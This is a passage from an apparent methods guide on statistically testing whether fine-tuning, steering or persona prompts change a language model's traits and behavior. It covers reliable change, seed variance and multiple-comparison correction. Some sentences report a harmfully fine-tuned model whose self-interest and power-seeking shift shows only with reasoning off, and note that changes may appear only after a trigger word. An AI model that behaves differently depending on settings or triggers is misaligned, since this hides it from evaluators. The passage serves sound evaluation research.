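Testing an unchanged model twice is the first check on the noise. Kaplan did this for 40 combinations of model and settings. On self-interest, the 95% confidence interval for the difference between the two tests excluded zero in two of the 40, the number expected by chance. If an unchanged model often seems to have changed, the researcher has underestimated the noise or made a mistake in the procedure.

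Clinical psychologists face a similar problem when a patient's score improves after therapy. Jacobson and Truax (1991), in *Clinical Significance*, describe the reliable change index (RC), which divides the change by the spread of changes that would occur if nothing had really happened:

SE = s × √(1 - r)

S_diff = √(2 × SE²)

RC = (score after - score before) / S_diff

Here, s is the standard deviation of scores in a group of people, r is the test's reliability and SE is the typical error in one score. S_diff is larger because both scores contain error. An RC above 1.96 or below -1.96 would occur less than 5% of the time without a real change. In Jacobson and Truax's example, s is 7.5, r is .80 and a patient's score rises from 32.5 to 47.5. This gives an SE of 3.35, an S_diff of 4.74 and an RC of 15 / 4.74 = 3.16, so the improvement is reliable.

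Whether a change counts as reliable depends heavily on r. *General Intellectual Humility Is Malleable Through AI-Mediated Reflective Dialogue* (2026), a study of people, uses Cronbach's alpha for r. This is risky for language models, whose alpha depends heavily on how many items are reverse-keyed. If s is 0.5 and alpha is .96, a change of 0.28 points counts as reliable, but if alpha is zero, the change has to reach 1.39 points. Measuring how much the difference between two models varies across configurations gives S_diff more directly.

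Psychologists also disagree about the formula for reliable change. *The standard error in the Jacobson and Truax Reliable Change Index* compares three ways of calculating the error. A later review, *Reliable change and the reliable change index*, advises researchers to describe their method in full.

Cacioli (2026), in *Beyond the Mean*, applied the index to single questions. Llama 3 and Llama 3.1 each answered 2,000 knowledge questions ten times. Cacioli calculated a separate error for each version, so that

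S_diff = √(SE1² + SE2²)

This version of the formula suits fine-tuning, which can change how much a model's scores vary. In *Evaluation Drift in LLM Personality Induction*, for example, fine-tuning made Big Five scores less variable.

Llama 3.1 was 1.6 percentage points more accurate overall, but this small gain hid larger changes in both directions. Among the 952 questions that were neither too easy nor too hard to show a change, accuracy reliably rose on 34% and fell on 28%. Some of this was regression toward the middle, since a question that a model always gets wrong can only improve. A trait average can hide the same pattern, so the items are worth checking separately. Single answers at temperature 0 missed 42% of the reliable changes found by repeated sampling, and a quarter of the changes they did show were not reliable.

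### A worked example

Suppose a researcher suspects that fine-tuning on harsh book reviews makes a model less agreeable. The control is the same model fine-tuned on plot summaries of similar length. The original and both fine-tuned models answer a balanced agreeableness scale, scored from 1 to 5, under the same 30 configurations.

After training on the reviews, the average score is 0.20 points lower than the original's. The 30 differences have a standard deviation of 0.30, so

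standard error = 0.30 / √30 = 0.0548

t = -0.20 / 0.0548 = -3.65

With 30 differences, chance alone would produce a t beyond 2.05 in either direction less than 5% of the time, so the fall is clear. If the researcher had used a different sample of configurations for each model, with the standard deviations of 0.5 from the earlier example, the standard error would have been 0.129 and t only -1.55.

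The control's score also falls, by 0.15 points with the same spread, which gives a t of -2.74. The part of the fall that is specific to the reviews is

-0.20 - (-0.15) = -0.05

If the errors in the two falls are independent, the standard error of this remainder is √(0.0548² + 0.0548²), or about 0.077, and t is about -0.65. The comparison therefore does not show an effect specific to harsh reviews. The fall after training on plot summaries was three-quarters as large as the original fall.

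The errors in the two falls may not be independent, because both falls are measured from the same original model. Subtracting one fall from the other cancels the original's score, so the researcher can compare the two fine-tuned models directly under each configuration. If the two falls had a correlation of .5 across configurations, the standard error would drop to 0.055, which is still larger than the remaining effect. The correlation would have to reach about .90 before a difference of 0.05 could be distinguished from noise.

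The reviews could still have had an effect of their own despite this result. Kaplan calculates the smallest change that a comparison would detect 80% of the time as 2.8 standard errors, or about 0.22 points here. A fall of 0.15 due to the reviews themselves would go undetected about half the time. The researcher can report the 90% confidence interval, -0.18 to +0.08, to show how large an effect could remain. Halving the smallest detectable change would take four times as many configurations, or 120.

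With one configuration instead of 30, the change would have to be much larger to stand out. Using 0.30 as S_diff, it would have to reach 1.96 × 0.30, or about 0.59 points. All 30 configurations use the same agreeableness items, so the calculation accounts for changes in wording and format but not for the choice of items.

### Repeat the training run

The t value of -3.65 comes from comparing two checkpoints, or saved versions of a model. A second training run on the same reviews would shuffle the examples differently and start from different random numbers, so it might produce a different score. Testing one checkpoint with more prompts measures that checkpoint more precisely, but it doesn't show what score another run would have produced.

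Let b be the standard deviation of scores between training runs, d the standard deviation of the differences across configurations, n the number of configurations for each run and k the number of runs for each dataset. If every run gets a fresh sample of configurations and the errors are independent, then the difference between the intervention and the control has

standard error = √(2 × (b² + d²/n) / k)

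The table uses the same d of 0.30 and assumes a b of 0.10.

| Training runs per dataset | Configurations per run | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 | 0.161 |
| 1 | 3,000 | 0.142 |
| 5 | 30 | 0.072 |

Increasing the number of configurations from 30 to 3,000 barely reduces the standard error, while using five training runs cuts it by more than half. A researcher who has only one run of each kind doesn't know b and usually leaves it out of the calculation. The worked example's standard error was only 0.077 because it left out b.

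Scores can vary a lot between training runs that differ only in their random seed, the number that sets the random choices made in training. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) reports harmfulness scores from 0.73 to 0.82 for a small Llama model trained five times on the same data with different seeds. Fine-tuning made the models more harmful in every case, so the direction of the change was more consistent than its size. *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (2025) found that some cognitive bias scores changed substantially between seeds, but that averages over three seeds were steadier.

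In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026), two of three otherwise identical training runs scored near 76% and the third scored 68.7%. This spread was larger than the effect of any change to the data or training recipe. Confirming the largest of those effects, 6.3 percentage points, would take about 11 runs per condition, and confirming an effect of 3.2 points would take about 40. The standard deviation estimated from three runs is also imprecise, at 4.4 points with a 95% interval from 2.3 to 27.7. Kaplan's repeated runs agreed much more closely, so the number of runs needed varies by project. A researcher who can do only one run should describe the result as a finding about that checkpoint.

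Activation steering and persona prompts have a weakness similar to that of fine-tuning, because a steering direction depends on the texts used to compute it and a persona depends on its exact wording. Computing another direction from new texts, or writing another description of the same character, serves the same purpose as a second training run.

### Correct for the number of traits

If a researcher tests eight traits separately at the 5% level and none has changed, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 34% (1 - 0.95⁸), assuming the tests are independent. The strictest common remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% threshold by the number of tests. This makes any false alarm unlikely but misses many real changes.

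Benjamini and Hochberg (1995), in *Controlling the False Discovery Rate*, proposed a less strict goal. If R is the number of changes a researcher declares significant and V is the number of those that are false alarms, the false discovery rate is the expected value of V / R, counted as zero when R is zero. To keep it at or below a chosen level q, the researcher sorts the m p-values from smallest to largest and finds the largest rank i for which

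p(i) ≤ (i / m) × q

Every trait up to that rank then counts as changed. The table applies the rule to invented results for eight traits, with q = 0.05.

| Rank | Trait | p-value | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Machiavellianism | 0.001 | 0.006 |
| 2 | Agreeableness | 0.008 | 0.013 |
| 3 | Psychopathy | 0.020 | 0.019 |
| 4 | Neuroticism | 0.021 | 0.025 |
| 5 | Openness | 0.045 | 0.031 |
| 6 | Narcissism | 0.200 | 0.038 |
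| 7 | Extraversion | 0.410 | 0.044 |
| 8 | Conscientiousness | 0.770 | 0.050 |

Neuroticism has the largest rank that meets its threshold, so the first four traits count as significant. This includes psychopathy, even though its p-value is slightly above its threshold. Five traits would have passed without correction, and only Machiavellianism would have passed with Bonferroni.

The correction matters more as the number of measures grows. Ong and colleagues applied it to more than 3,000 pairs of behaviors in each model, where an uncorrected 5% significance threshold could have produced over 150 false side effects. Comparing several models also adds tests. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (Mandujano Reyes, 2026) combines question-by-question pairing with a correction for the number of models, which would suit a study with an original model,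 a treated model and a control.

Benjamini and Hochberg's proof assumes independent tests, but a model's trait scores are often correlated. It is therefore better to name one or two main traits in advance and treat the rest as exploratory. Their correction also addresses only chance differences, not bias such as a new tendency to agree with questionnaire items.

### Test behavior in separate conversations

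The behavioral test should use the same models and controls as the questionnaire, but in new conversations. *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs* showed that a questionnaire can influence what a model does later in the same conversation. The researcher should choose the behavior in advance and state how it should change if the trait has changed. For agreeableness, the behavior might be how considerately the model replies to a rude customer.

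Whoever grades the replies should not know which model wrote them. A judge model's errors mostly cancel out if it makes the same ones before and after the intervention, as Kaplan points out, unless the judge can't recognize that kind of change. In Kaplan's comparisons, the grading accounted for only 2% to 16% of the noise, so adding questions would have improved precision more than finding a better judge.

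A test should also cover the settings in which people might use the model. Kaplan's Qwen model can reason before it answers. After a few hundred tokens of reasoning, the version trained on 75% harmful advice scored within three percentage points of the control on self-interest, but with reasoning off it scored 30 points lower than the control. Its activations had also moved 71% of the way toward those of the fully harmful version on a measure of power-seeking. A test run only with reasoning on would therefore have missed a large change. The effect may differ in other models, since this is one small model whose training examples contained no reasoning.

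The table lists the four possible outcomes. A shift is a difference from the neutral control that is larger than the noise, including variation between training runs. The dark triad models that Lulla and colleagues trained come closest to the first row, although the study had no neutral control.

| Questionnaire answers | Behavior | What the result warrants |
|---|---|---|
| Shift | Shifts | The intervention changed more than the model's self-description. If the behavior moved as the trait predicts, the trait's name is a fair summary for the behaviors tested. |
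| Shift | No shift found | The intervention changed how the model describes itself or uses the answer scale. The result doesn't support a warning about its behavior, although behaviors outside the test may have changed. |
| No shift found | Shifts | The intervention changed the model and the questionnaire missed it. The behavioral result stands, and the questionnaire is unsuitable for monitoring this kind of change. |
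| No shift found | No shift found | Any change in the measured traits and behaviors is probably smaller than the tests could detect, under the settings tested. This doesn't clear the model, because a change could lie outside the items, appear only with reasoning off or after a trigger word, or be canceled by an opposite change in answering habits. |
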